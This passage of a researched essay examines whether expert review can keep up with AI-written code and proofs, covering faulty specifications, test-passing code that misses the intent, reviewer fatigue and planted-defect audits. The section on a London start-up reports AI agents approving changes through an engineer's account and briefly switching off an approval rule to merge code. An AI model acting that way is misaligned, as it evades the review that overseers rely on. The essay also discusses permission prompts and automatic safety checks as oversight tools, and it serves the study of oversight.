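Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, both long involved with Mathlib, have proposed a more radical rule for AI-written mathematics. A separate Lean library called "merely true" would accept contributions without human review. As the name suggests, its theorems would have to be proved but would not have to be general, tidy, well documented or different from what the library already contains. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, reproduces the plan and comments on it.

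Maintainers would approve each account once, after confirming that it belonged to an identifiable person, laboratory or company. A program would then compile every contribution and automatically accept any without errors, unfinished proofs or added axioms. Contributors could rewrite or delete each other's work, but vandalism would lead to increasingly long suspensions. Whenever Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the library would do the same and delete every file that no longer compiled. Anyone, including an AI agent, could repair and restore a deleted file.

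The plan would protect Mathlib's reviewers by letting people submit AI-generated work somewhere else. The blogger approves of that but worries that the deletions could regularly wipe out large parts of the library, and would rather keep broken proofs and mark them for repair. People might also have to settle disputes over whether a file should have been deleted, which would bring back some of the work the plan is meant to avoid. Companies may prefer to keep their results in private collections where they can claim full credit.

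A larger burden falls on the library's users, who still have to read a theorem's statement and definitions before relying on it. Whether skipping review saves expert time therefore depends on how often people use the theorems. If people use only 100 of a library's 10,000 theorems, reading each one on first use takes 100 readings instead of 10,000. But if 200 people each check those 100 theorems separately, they do 20,000 readings, twice as many as reviewing the whole library at the start would have taken. A shared record of who has already checked what, like the Palomar registry, would avoid most of the repetition.

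Morrison and Commelin have also expressed doubts about unreviewed mathematics. Both signed a statement by Avigad and colleagues arguing that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it and that a poor formalisation of known results is worse than none. In the statement's example, a company's AI system formalised a theorem on sphere packing that another team was already working on. That team tried to clean up the AI-generated code, found this more trouble than it was worth and started again, still with plenty of help from AI. The two positions are compatible if "merely true" serves as a store of raw material and training data, but not if its existence discourages people from writing a better version.

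### Evidence that a rule has worked

A shorter queue is weak evidence of success, since a project can empty its queue by rejecting everything. Evaluating each remedy also requires measuring whether it merely moved the burden elsewhere.

| Remedy | Evidence of success | Evidence that the cost has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on submissions | Fewer papers per reviewer, with many authors at the cap | Authors send the rest to other conferences or use colleagues' names |
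| Author videos | Papers rejected for poor talks also do badly when experts read them | Other venues accept many of those papers |
| Compulsory reviewing | Area chairs need less time for each decision | Area chairs discard reports and review papers themselves |
| Limits on newcomers | Shorter waits, and newcomers still become maintainers | Fewer new maintainers several years later |
| Paid reviewers | Shorter waits for final decisions | Volunteers leave, or maintainers' queues grow |
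| Library without human review | Other projects build on its theorems | Each user has to check the same statements again |

The hardest loss to measure is the good work that a rule blocks, because normally nobody reads it. A project could estimate this loss by reviewing a random sample of what was blocked. If a rule blocks 1,000 pull requests and reviewers find that 5 out of a random 100 were worth accepting, the rule has probably blocked about 50 good changes, but with such a small sample the true number could be below 20 or above 100. Reading the sample would take about a tenth of the reviewing time the rule saved.

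## How often specifications and tests miss what was meant

How much expert time is needed depends partly on how often work passes every machine check but isn't what people wanted. This matters most to those who would read only the specification, because a proof can't reveal a fault in the statement it proves. Researchers have counted such faults in specifications for programs, in formal statements of mathematical problems and in code that passes its tests. Their figures range from a few per cent to nearly 80%, largely because some counted faults among everything written and others only among work that passed the checks.

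### Specifications for 1,006 programming problems

The most detailed count comes from *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,006 exercises from LeetCode and Codeforces, websites where programmers practise and compete. Each exercise has a formal specification, a Rust program, and a proof that the program meets the specification. Experts wrote all three by hand for 91 exercises, and an AI coding agent drafted them for the other 915 for experts to review. Of the 1,006 specifications, 132 (13.1%) needed correcting.

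| How the fault came to light | Specifications corrected |
|---|---|
| Experts reviewed the agent's drafts | 45 |
| A program tried deliberately wrong outputs on the postcondition | 60 |
| Experts read the postconditions that the program could not handle | 13 |
| Two experts read each precondition | 14 |

Each program had passed the website's own tests, so a proof that it met the specification was good evidence that the specification allowed correct answers. But the proof would also succeed if the specification allowed wrong answers too, and at least 73 of the 132 faults were of that kind. Experts had already spent about seven minutes checking each draft for faults. They found 45 of all kinds but missed the 60 that the wrong outputs later exposed.

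LeetCode problem 1276 shows how small such a fault can be. A jumbo burger takes four slices of tomato and one of cheese, and a small burger takes two slices of tomato and one of cheese. Given the number of slices of each, the program must return how many burgers of each size would use them all up, or an empty list if no combination does. With 16 slices of tomato and 7 of cheese, the answer is one jumbo burger and six small ones. A solution exists whenever the number of tomato slices is even and is from two to four times the number of cheese slices.

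The agent's draft included this condition in only one direction. It required the stock to allow a solution if the output has two numbers. An empty output doesn't have two numbers, so a program that always returned the empty list would pass, like the sorting program that returns nothing. The corrected version replaces a one-way arrow in the code with a two-way arrow. It requires two numbers exactly when a solution exists, so the empty list now fails for 16 and 7. One of the two experts who reviewed the draft initially missed the fault.

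The 13% rate may understate the rate for software in general, because these exercises come with precise descriptions. Brugger and colleagues found that 11 of the 29 practitioners whose interviews they analysed thought verification was feasible only with well-defined requirements, or of limited use without them. Xie and colleagues also left out many exercises that their verification tool couldn't handle. But the rate describes drafts by an AI agent from early 2026, and newer models may write better ones. When Xie and colleagues tested ten models in the spring, the best, GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.5% of the exercises but a correct specification for only 57.2%.

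Twelve of the 29 practitioners interviewed described finding bugs in code or its specification as a success. The interviews can't provide an error rate, because the practitioners chose which projects to discuss and most of them help develop the tools they use.

### Bugs in verified systems

Specifications also contain assumptions about the world outside the program. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three systems that keep copies of data on several computers and that their developers had proved correct. In more than eight months of searching, they found no errors in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. They found 16 bugs elsewhere: two in specifications, three in the verification tools and 11 in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to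 the network and the disk.

One server's proof, for example, assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request. The proof was valid, but the assumption was false, and the server crashed when only part of a request arrived. Another system's specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once, so a duplicated message could make the same request take effect twice.

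These were research prototypes, and three are too few to show how often verified software fails today. But the pattern supports concentrating expert attention on specifications. Fonseca and colleagues found that mature unverified systems had many bugs in their protocols, whereas the bugs in the verified systems were mostly in a few hundred lines of code at the boundary. A testing kit they built for that boundary could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

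### Formal statements of mathematical problems

Mathematicians have recorded similar errors in formal statements of theorems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the public collection that supplied most of the statements for Adamczewski and Bloom's test of AI systems. The collection contains 7,559 statements in Lean, and its maintainers have fixed 291 that did not express the intended mathematics. In 252 of these (87%), the original wording was sound but the translation into Lean was wrong. Another 23 went wrong because the original relied on a convention that specialists take for granted, and 16 because the source contained an error.

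Many translation errors come from quirks of Lean. One contributor wanted to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives every polynomial an endless list of coefficients, with zeros after the last nonzero one. Zero is even, so no polynomial could satisfy the definition, although it looked right for polynomials as people usually write them.

An audit of 100 statements from an early release found at least 14 that were unfaithful, even though people who knew both Lean and the mathematics had reviewed every contribution. Seven of the 14 differed slightly in meaning from the intended statements but were at least as hard to prove, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, so an AI system could get credit for proving too little. This means about 3% of the statements are harmful when comparing AI systems. The seven that differed slightly could also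 be a problem for someone who wants to use the theorems, bringing the total to ten, because a proof of a slightly different statement may not give them what they need.

### What "density" means in Erdős's problem 741

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran an AI agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then in this collection (*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, 2026). It resolved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each, and experts on the team checked that the nine statements were faithful. The kernel accepted all nine proofs, but Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the statements came from only seven problems, and they consider only four of those unambiguously resolved. For one of the others, the agent settled two of three parts. For another, it settled only a variant, though Erdős had posed that too.

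The remaining problem, number 741, depends on what Erdős meant by "density". To find the density of a set of whole numbers, one takes the share of the numbers up to *N* that belong to the set and lets *N* grow. For even numbers this share settles at one half, but for numbers that begin with the digit 1 it never settles. It is about 1/9 at 999, rises to about 5/9 at 1,999, falls back to 1/9 at 9,999, and keeps moving between the two. This set therefore has no density in the strict sense, but mathematicians call 1/9 its lower density and 5/9 its upper density.

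Problem 741 concerns a set *A* and *A* + *A*, the set of all sums of two members of *A*. Suppose *A* + *A* has positive density. Part of the problem is whether one can always split *A* into two pieces, *A*₁ and *A*₂, so that *A*₁ + *A*₁ and *A*₂ + *A*₂ both have positive density. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741* states three versions of this question in Lean.

| Reading of "positive density" | Answer |
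|---|---|
| The share settles at a positive number | No |
| The upper density is positive | Yes |
| The lower density is positive | Open as of September 2026 |

The agent proved both of the known answers, which are consistent. In the counterexample to the strict reading, some split still gives both sets of sums a positive upper density. That split fails the strict reading only because at least one of the shares never converges. A mathematician might reasonably feel that this "no" relies on a technicality, but it correctly answers the question as written. Tsoukalas and colleagues counted the problem as solved on the upper-density reading, and Bloom's website also lists it as solved.

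Bloom has had to make many such decisions. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously or unclearly, and describes Bloom's curation of the list as crucial.

### From 700 problems to 13 answers

The largest gap between correct answers and intended ones appeared when Google DeepMind ran its research agent, Aletheia, on 700 Erdős problems in December 2025. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. An AI verifier passed 212 of its answers, but people found only 63 technically correct, and only 13 of those addressed the intended question. Four of the 13 were new answers to all or part of a problem.

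The other 50 correct answers (79% of the 63) did not address the intended question. Feng and colleagues traced most of these to terms with more than one accepted meaning. The intended meanings are explained on Bloom's website, but nobody had given Aletheia those explanations, and doing so would probably have prevented many of the failures. In other cases the problem itself was misstated. Problem 75 matched Erdős's own paper word for word, and Aletheia solved it correctly, but outside experts then concluded that Erdős had written it down wrongly.

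This 79% is far above the 14% of faulty statements in the audit, partly because a misstated problem is often much easier than the intended one, so an AI system is more likely to solve it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 open problems are misstated in a way that makes them easy. A system that solves 80% of the easy ones and 1% of the rest will produce 40 irrelevant answers and about 10 relevant ones. The misstated problems are 5% of the total but account for about 80% of those solved.

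The same arithmetic suggests that the proportion will fall as AI improves. If the system could solve half of the genuine problems, it would produce 475 relevant answers alongside the 40 irrelevant ones, and only 8% of its correct answers would fail to address the intended problem. Systems have improved greatly since December 2025, so the earlier figure of four out of five may no longer hold. Checking whether an answer solves the intended problem remains most important where success is rare and surprising.

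Writing a formal statement can help with misread questions, because it forces someone to choose between meanings. Feng and colleagues argue that formal verification can't help with such questions, and they are right about the proof itself. Erdős's problem 728, for example, lacked a necessary upper limit, which made the literal question trivial. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that an early AI-assisted proof settled one version, but nobody was sure it was the version Erdős had intended. A later formal proof, in January 2026, settled the problem to mathematicians' satisfaction. *Formal Conjectures* also reports that its contributors' work regularly leads Bloom to clarify problems on the website.

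### Code that passes its tests

Ordinary code seldom has a formal specification, so tests serve as a substitute. In March 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measured how often code that passes its tests would satisfy the people responsible for it. The code came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source projects, where an automated grader runs tests on each proposed change. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Nearly all of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

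To allow for disagreement among maintainers, METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

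The maintainers rejected code that had passed the tests mainly because it did not fix the issue, broke other code, or was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons show that the tests missed faulty behaviour. The tests were never meant to measure writing quality or adherence to conventions, so the 24-point gap overstates how often they were wrong about what the code does. The gap also reflects the study's conditions, because the AI agents had one attempt each and could not respond to comments as human contributors normally can. METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems.

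The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the rejection rate is weak evidence about current agents. Flaws in the tests are a more lasting problem. Many developers have moved to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and five experienced engineers then reviewed each one.

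In much of that 30%, the tests reject good work because they require details that the instructions never mentioned. Other tests check too little and let incomplete work through. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69. When AI agents investigated the same flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, the figure was 4.1%, or about 30. The true number could be higher than either figure because the engineers reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged.

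### Ways to catch a faulty specification

Programs generated the wrong outputs that exposed 60 faults in VeriContest, so the method is easy to repeat. Xie and colleagues started with a correct program for each exercise and recorded its outputs. They had a language model introduce plausible mistakes into the program, used a tool to make small mechanical changes such as swapping one operator for another, and altered some correct outputs directly. This produced a median of 2,610 wrong outputs per exercise, all of which a sound postcondition should reject.

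One exercise asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, and the draft postcondition accepted the answer −9 and −8. A person can see that a list has no such positions without being an expert in formal logic. But the method needs a trusted program to supply the right answers, and if a question has several right answers, someone must confirm that an altered output is wrong. The program that ran these checks also covered fewer problems as they got harder. It could not handle 5% of LeetCode's easy exercises, 18% of its hard ones and 41% of the harder exercises from Codeforces.

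Mathematicians can test a formal definition on known cases. Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model translate 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers into Lean. Before their agent could attempt a conjecture, it had to prove that the formal definition gave the correct first few terms of the sequence. This check would usually catch an error in the definition, but it might miss an error in the statement of the conjecture, so people still reviewed the statements the agent proved.

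Another approach is to let AI systems try to prove and disprove every statement. If a system settles a famous open problem in a few minutes, the formal statement is probably wrong. *Formal Conjectures* does this regularly and reports that inspecting the results mainly reveals faulty statements. This saves expert time because people inspect only the surprising results, but it misses faulty statements that the AI system can't yet prove or disprove.

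Translating a specification back into plain language, as Kleppmann proposes, could let people who can't read Lean or Verus check it. Ideally the translator would not see the original wording, because it might then repeat what the author meant instead of what the formula means. *Formal Conjectures* uses a related check: AI tools compare each formal statement with its source and flag differences for people to review. It is unclear how many faults back-translation would catch, but it would probably miss the one in problem 741. A faithful translation of the strict version would use the words "positive density", as Erdős did, so the reader would see no difference.

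A second expert can find any kind of fault. In VeriContest, two experts read all 1,006 preconditions, which are usually simple, and disagreed about 13. All 13 needed correcting, as did one other. On average, a single reader would have missed nearly half of these 14 known faults.

Two readers probably miss some faults as well. They read the 152 postconditions that the wrong-output program could not handle and found 13 faults, ten of which only one reader had noticed at first. Presumably both had noticed the other three, so each reader noticed eight on average, three of which the other had also noticed. If their oversights were independent, each would catch about 3/8 of all faults, and both would miss 5/8 × 5/8, or 39%. The 13 known faults would be the other 61%, so there would be about 21 in total, with eight still undiscovered. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and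 it would be too low if both readers tended to overlook the same things.

| Method | Expert time it needs |
|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong outputs | Little, if a trusted program already exists |
| Known cases of a definition | Little, though someone must know the right values |
| Automatic attempts at proof and disproof | Some, to interpret each surprising result |
| Translation into plain language | Little for everyday software, more for research mathematics |
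| Two independent readers | Two experts for every specification |

Agreeing on the formal statement before anyone has a proof also helps, because the person claiming the result can't choose a convenient wording, and Comparator can confirm that the statement hasn't changed. But people may still disagree about whether it is the right statement. In 2026, OpenAI announced that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. Its Lean proof used a statement that *Formal Conjectures* had already published, with only technical changes. Even so, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), people disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal one.

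Sometimes only the person who asked the question can settle what it means. Problem 57 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems asks whether two families of functions are the same. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent solved it for real-valued functions. Green then told them that he had meant complex-valued functions. A numerical search suggested a counterexample, and the agent proved that this counterexample settled the intended version too. Erdős died in 1996, so Bloom and other specialists have to work out from his papers what his problems were meant to ask.

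## Whether approved code has been read

A careful reader could catch many of the faults that get past tests and proofs, such as a program that always returns nothing. But when a reviewer approves a change, GitHub, a widely used site for storing and sharing code, records only the account name, the version approved, the time and any comments. Nobody can tell from an approval without comments whether the reviewer read the code. If people read less closely as volume rises, a team could keep approving every change while its verification capacity fell.

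### Why attentive people miss faults

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI wrote code. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter or more in each later half hour, although the jumps were no harder to see.

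People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to give up each search sooner.

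Help from a machine can make people less observant, which is part of automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that announced events needing a response, but it failed to announce six events that the gauges showed. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of these events, and students without it to 97%.

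*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews this research and concludes that overreliance on automation affects experts as well as novices, that simple practice or instructions don't prevent it, and that it is most likely when other tasks compete for attention. Code reviewers nearly always have other tasks. Feeling accountable seems to help. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

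Spotting a tool in a picture takes seconds, while reviewing code takes minutes or hours of reasoning. The percentages may therefore be different for code review, although the same pressures apply.

### Better machine checks leave rarer faults

Suppose a team has 1,000 changes to review, of which 100 are faulty. A new machine check rejects 90 of the faulty changes and none of the sound ones. The table uses the miss rates from the luggage experiment.

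| | Reviewers alone | Machine check first |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that people read | 1,000 | 910 |
| Faulty changes among them | 100 (10%) | 10 (1.1%) |
| Share of those that reviewers miss | 16% | 30% |
| Faulty changes that reviewers catch | 84 | 7 |
| Faulty changes that get through | 16 | 3 |
| Reviews for each fault caught | 12 | 130 |

The machine check is well worth having, because it cuts the number of faults that get through from 16 to 3. But reviewers now read 130 changes for each fault they catch, and they miss nearly twice the share of faults they missed before. They are therefore a weaker safeguard if the machine check breaks or the AI system that writes the code starts making mistakes the check can't detect.

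The faults that remain are also likely to be harder to see, since machines remove the obvious ones. In that case reviewers would do even worse than the table suggests.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

Coding agents such as Claude Code can ask for the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless.

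To test whether people read what they approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

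The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked. Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to recognise. Requiring both the check and a tester to approve each command would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to justify turning auto mode on by default. The testers' own files weren't at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers working on a real project, or they may have been more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a comparison between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may simply have been quicker to click. Even so, testers missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands,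 which is hard to reconcile with careful reading.

Users do object to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and people usually have an opinion about what they want built.

### Large changes and fast reviews

People also appear to find fewer defects when they review code quickly. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied developers on a training course who recorded their review times and defects. Those who read at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half the defects, and speed mattered even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for differences in ability. The developers were reviewing their own short exercises, so the exact rate may not apply to a colleague's code.

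*Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (Cohen 2006) describes a study by SmartBear, which sells review software, of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. In 87% of the reviews done faster than 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average. But nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Simple code has fewer defects and is quicker to read, which could produce the same pattern even if every reviewer was careful.

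A reviewer reading 200 lines an hour needs five hours for a 1,000-line change. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that changes at Salesforce regularly exceeded that size after AI tools increased the volume of code by about 30%, yet the time reviewers spent on the largest changes levelled off or fell. They infer that reviewers were no longer engaging meaningfully with these changes. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the largest changes now contained more repetitive code. They give no figures for review time, and their post introduces Salesforce's own review tool.

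Meta's reviewers face a larger increase. *What are code reviews even for*, by DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, reports that the number of lines in a typical change at Meta rose 106% in a year, and the number of changes per developer per month rose 51%. Together these imply roughly three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same year.

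The largest dataset comes from Faros, which also sells such tools. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* uses two years of activity logs from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. In the high-use quarters, the median time a change spent in review was 441.5% higher, and merges without any review were up 31.3%.

The first figure measures how long a change stays in review, including hours when nobody is reading it, so it can rise even if reviewers spend less time reading. The second is a relative increase, and the starting level isn't given. If 10% of merges had no review before, about 13% would have none now, but if the earlier share was 1%, it would now be only about 1.3%. It is also unclear whether the 31.3% refers to the number of unreviewed merges or their share. Merges per developer rose 16.2%, so if the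 31.3% is an increase in unreviewed merges per developer, their share rose by only about 13%. Comparing each team with itself removes lasting differences between teams, but not the effects of other changes that happened as AI use grew.

### How people review AI-written changes

Developers complain about the burden of review in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), by Baltes, Cheong and Treude, who analysed 1,154 posts from the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News. The paper describes review as a *tragedy of the commons*, in which people overuse a shared resource, here reviewers' time, because most of the harm falls on others. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. At half an hour per request, each reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day on review.

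Baltes and colleagues found the posts by searching for "ai slop", an insult for low-quality AI output, so the posts show what irritated developers say, not how common their experience is. Better AI may not solve the problem. A follow-up by the same team, *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026), cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. By October 2026 he was receiving few invented security reports but still many accurate AI-assisted ones, which often ran to hundreds of lines.

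In *Code Review Surrender & Exploitation*, Greiler separates two problems that these complaints mix together. In the first, reviewers still value review but can't keep up, so they approve code after a superficial look or stop reviewing. In the second, authors submit code they haven't checked, and the reviewer is the first person to examine it seriously. Making authors check their work would address the second problem but might not solve the first.

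*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, compares what happens to pull requests from AI agents and from people. It found no recorded review for 61% of the 33,596 agent pull requests it examined, but the comparison changes when it is limited to projects that received pull requests from both agents and people.

| Who reviewed the change | Written by AI agents (9,616) | Written by people (5,574) |
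|---|---|---|
| Nobody on record | 29% | 35% |
| AI only | 41% | 35% |
| People and AI | 24% | 14% |
| People only | 6% | 17% |

In these projects, at least one person reviewed about 30% of the AI-written changes and 31% of the human-written ones, but what people wrote differed. On AI-written changes, 26% of people's comments were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% on human-written changes. About 66% were in the category that includes evaluation, compared with 94%. That category also includes remarks such as "thanks", so it overstates how much evaluation took place. However, the developer who directed the agent may have checked its work even when no review was recorded.

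Developers may spend longer looking at code they believe an AI wrote. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were falsely labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer for more complex code. The length of their eye movements, which indicates how closely people inspect a text, did not change. These were one-hour laboratory sessions, so they show how people treat labelled code when they have time to read, not when they are busy.

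### Approvals submitted by agents

Sometimes the reviewer named in the record did not submit the approval. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London start-up with three engineers that required every change to be approved by someone other than its author. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 changes merged into the main code (excluding routine bot updates) met this rule. But for 71 of them, the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions personally and left others to the agents, and had kept no record of which.

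Agents had also used the same account to switch the rule off before it was firmly in place. On 25 September, one agent lifted it for administrators, and agents merged nine changes before restoring it about two hours later. Manji suggests giving agents their own accounts and counting approvals only from a list of people. This would exclude agents' approvals, but people on the list could still approve code without reading it.

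One of the other two engineers has AI agents read each change, run the tests and draft a review, then checks their findings and decides whether to approve. Both engineers told Manji that their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data. In one case, a new test had passed the automatic checks but failed three times out of five on the engineer's own machine. In another, the engineer approved two changes on condition that someone first corrected a misleading figure. The system counted the approvals but not the condition, so both changes went in uncorrected.

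### Rubber-stamping or justified trust

A fast approval may be reasonable. GitHub cancelled 106 approvals at Manji's company because the code had changed since the reviewer approved it. In 29 of them, the latest change only brought the proposal up to date with the main code. A reviewer who confirmed that and approved again within seconds was not being careless.

Approval rates can't show whether a reviewer has read the code either. Two reviewers could each receive 1,000 changes, 30 of them faulty, and each approve 970. The first rejects 24 faulty changes and 6 sound ones. The second rejects 30 without reading any, and catches about one faulty change by luck. Both have an approval rate of 97%, though only the first reviewer's decisions depend on whether the code is faulty. They might even take the same time if the first is an expert with good tools.

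Other signs are weaker. Careful reviewers usually spend longer on risky code and can say what they checked, but they could do both and still miss a fault. Bugs found later are better evidence, but they can take months to appear, and a team with few bugs may have good authors rather than good reviewers.

A team can also have good reason to trust an author or a machine check without reading the change. For example, it might know from long experience that an agent's documentation changes are almost always fine. It would then be better to drop the approval requirement for those changes than to count an approval given without reading as a second check.

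### Planting defects

The most direct test is to put known faults into the review queue and count how many the reviewers find. A team could take a change it has already examined thoroughly, add a fault that its tests don't catch, and submit the change as usual. Someone who knows about the fault must make sure it never reaches users. The team should also submit sound changes for comparison, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every fault.

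Waiting for natural faults gives too little data to measure a team's detection rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 1,000 items with 20 defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A team that found 24 of 40 planted faults could estimate its detection rate at 60%, give or take about 15 points.

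The team would compare quiet and busy periods to learn whether volume affects detection. It would need about 95 planted faults in each to show reliably that detection had fallen from 60% to 40%. A team that merges 130 changes and plants six faults a week would need more than seven months, so this test suits large companies or groups of projects that share results.

Planted faults can mislead if they are more obvious than real ones. They also make faults more common, which may make reviewers more alert and raise the measured detection rate. The extra alertness could be useful. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which tests screeners and keeps them in practice. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) later found that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and immediate feedback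 improved detection of rare targets afterwards.

Reviewers should agree in advance that they may be tested with flawed code. In 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota angered the maintainers of Linux by secretly submitting flawed patches to study the review process, and a senior maintainer barred the university from contributing.

Anthropic's planted-defect experiment tested the review of permission requests, not code. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in their four files, but they told participants that they would not assess performance, and they did not score how many faults people found. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), which is based on a questionnaire, lists reviewers' automation bias and fatigue among the effects of AI-written changes that still need controlled and field studies. The claim that rising volume has made code reviewers miss more faults is therefore plausible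 but unproven.

### Small changes, sorting by risk and cheap checks

The evidence on reading speed supports smaller changes, which reviewers can finish before their attention fades. But splitting 1,000 lines into five parts doesn't shorten the total reading time, which is still five hours at 200 lines an hour, and a reviewer who sees each part separately may miss a fault in how the parts fit together. Authors help more by removing unneeded code, as Lamb persuaded one contributor to do.

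Sorting by risk saves more time because people can skip most of the work. In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Osmani (2026) would give a configuration change an automatic check and a glance, while payment code would get tests, two different AI reviewers, a human owner and a security review. Sorting can also make faults common again among the items people see. An early version of Anthropic's automatic check blocked 83% of a set of 52 genuinely unwanted actions and 0.4% of ordinary ones. At those rates, if 50 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would flag about 41 of them and 40 harmless ones. About half of the actions sent to a reviewer would then be dangerous, instead of one in 200.

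But nobody would look at the other nine dangerous actions, so a team that sorts by risk should also read a random sample of the work it considers safe, and plant some faults in that work. There is some evidence from real use that sorting helps. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

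People are more likely to check when checking takes little effort compared with the alternatives. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when the maze was hard and they made the answer easy to verify, but helped little when checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze.

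Baltes and colleagues propose that when someone submits a bug fix with a new test, a program should run that test on the old code. If the test passes there, it doesn't detect the bug. Reviewers can see that result in seconds, but might need half an hour to work it out from the code. A program can also introduce small errors into the new code to see whether the tests fail. Projects haven't yet measured how much these checks improve review.

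Approval takes a single click, and no check can take less effort than that, so teams may also need to make approval more demanding. They could require reviewers to record what they ran and what happened, at least for risky changes. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent experts pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without help from AI. If nobody could adequately explain a quarter of a laboratory's work, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of exposing at least one such case. If the share were 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. Audits would not replace planted defects, because people who understand their code well can still overlook a fault in it.

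## How well referees find errors in papers

In the 1990s, medical journals were testing referees by planting errors in papers, something software teams have rarely done with their own reviewers. These trials show how much expert review caught before anyone could use AI to write a paper or a review.

### Planted errors in medical papers

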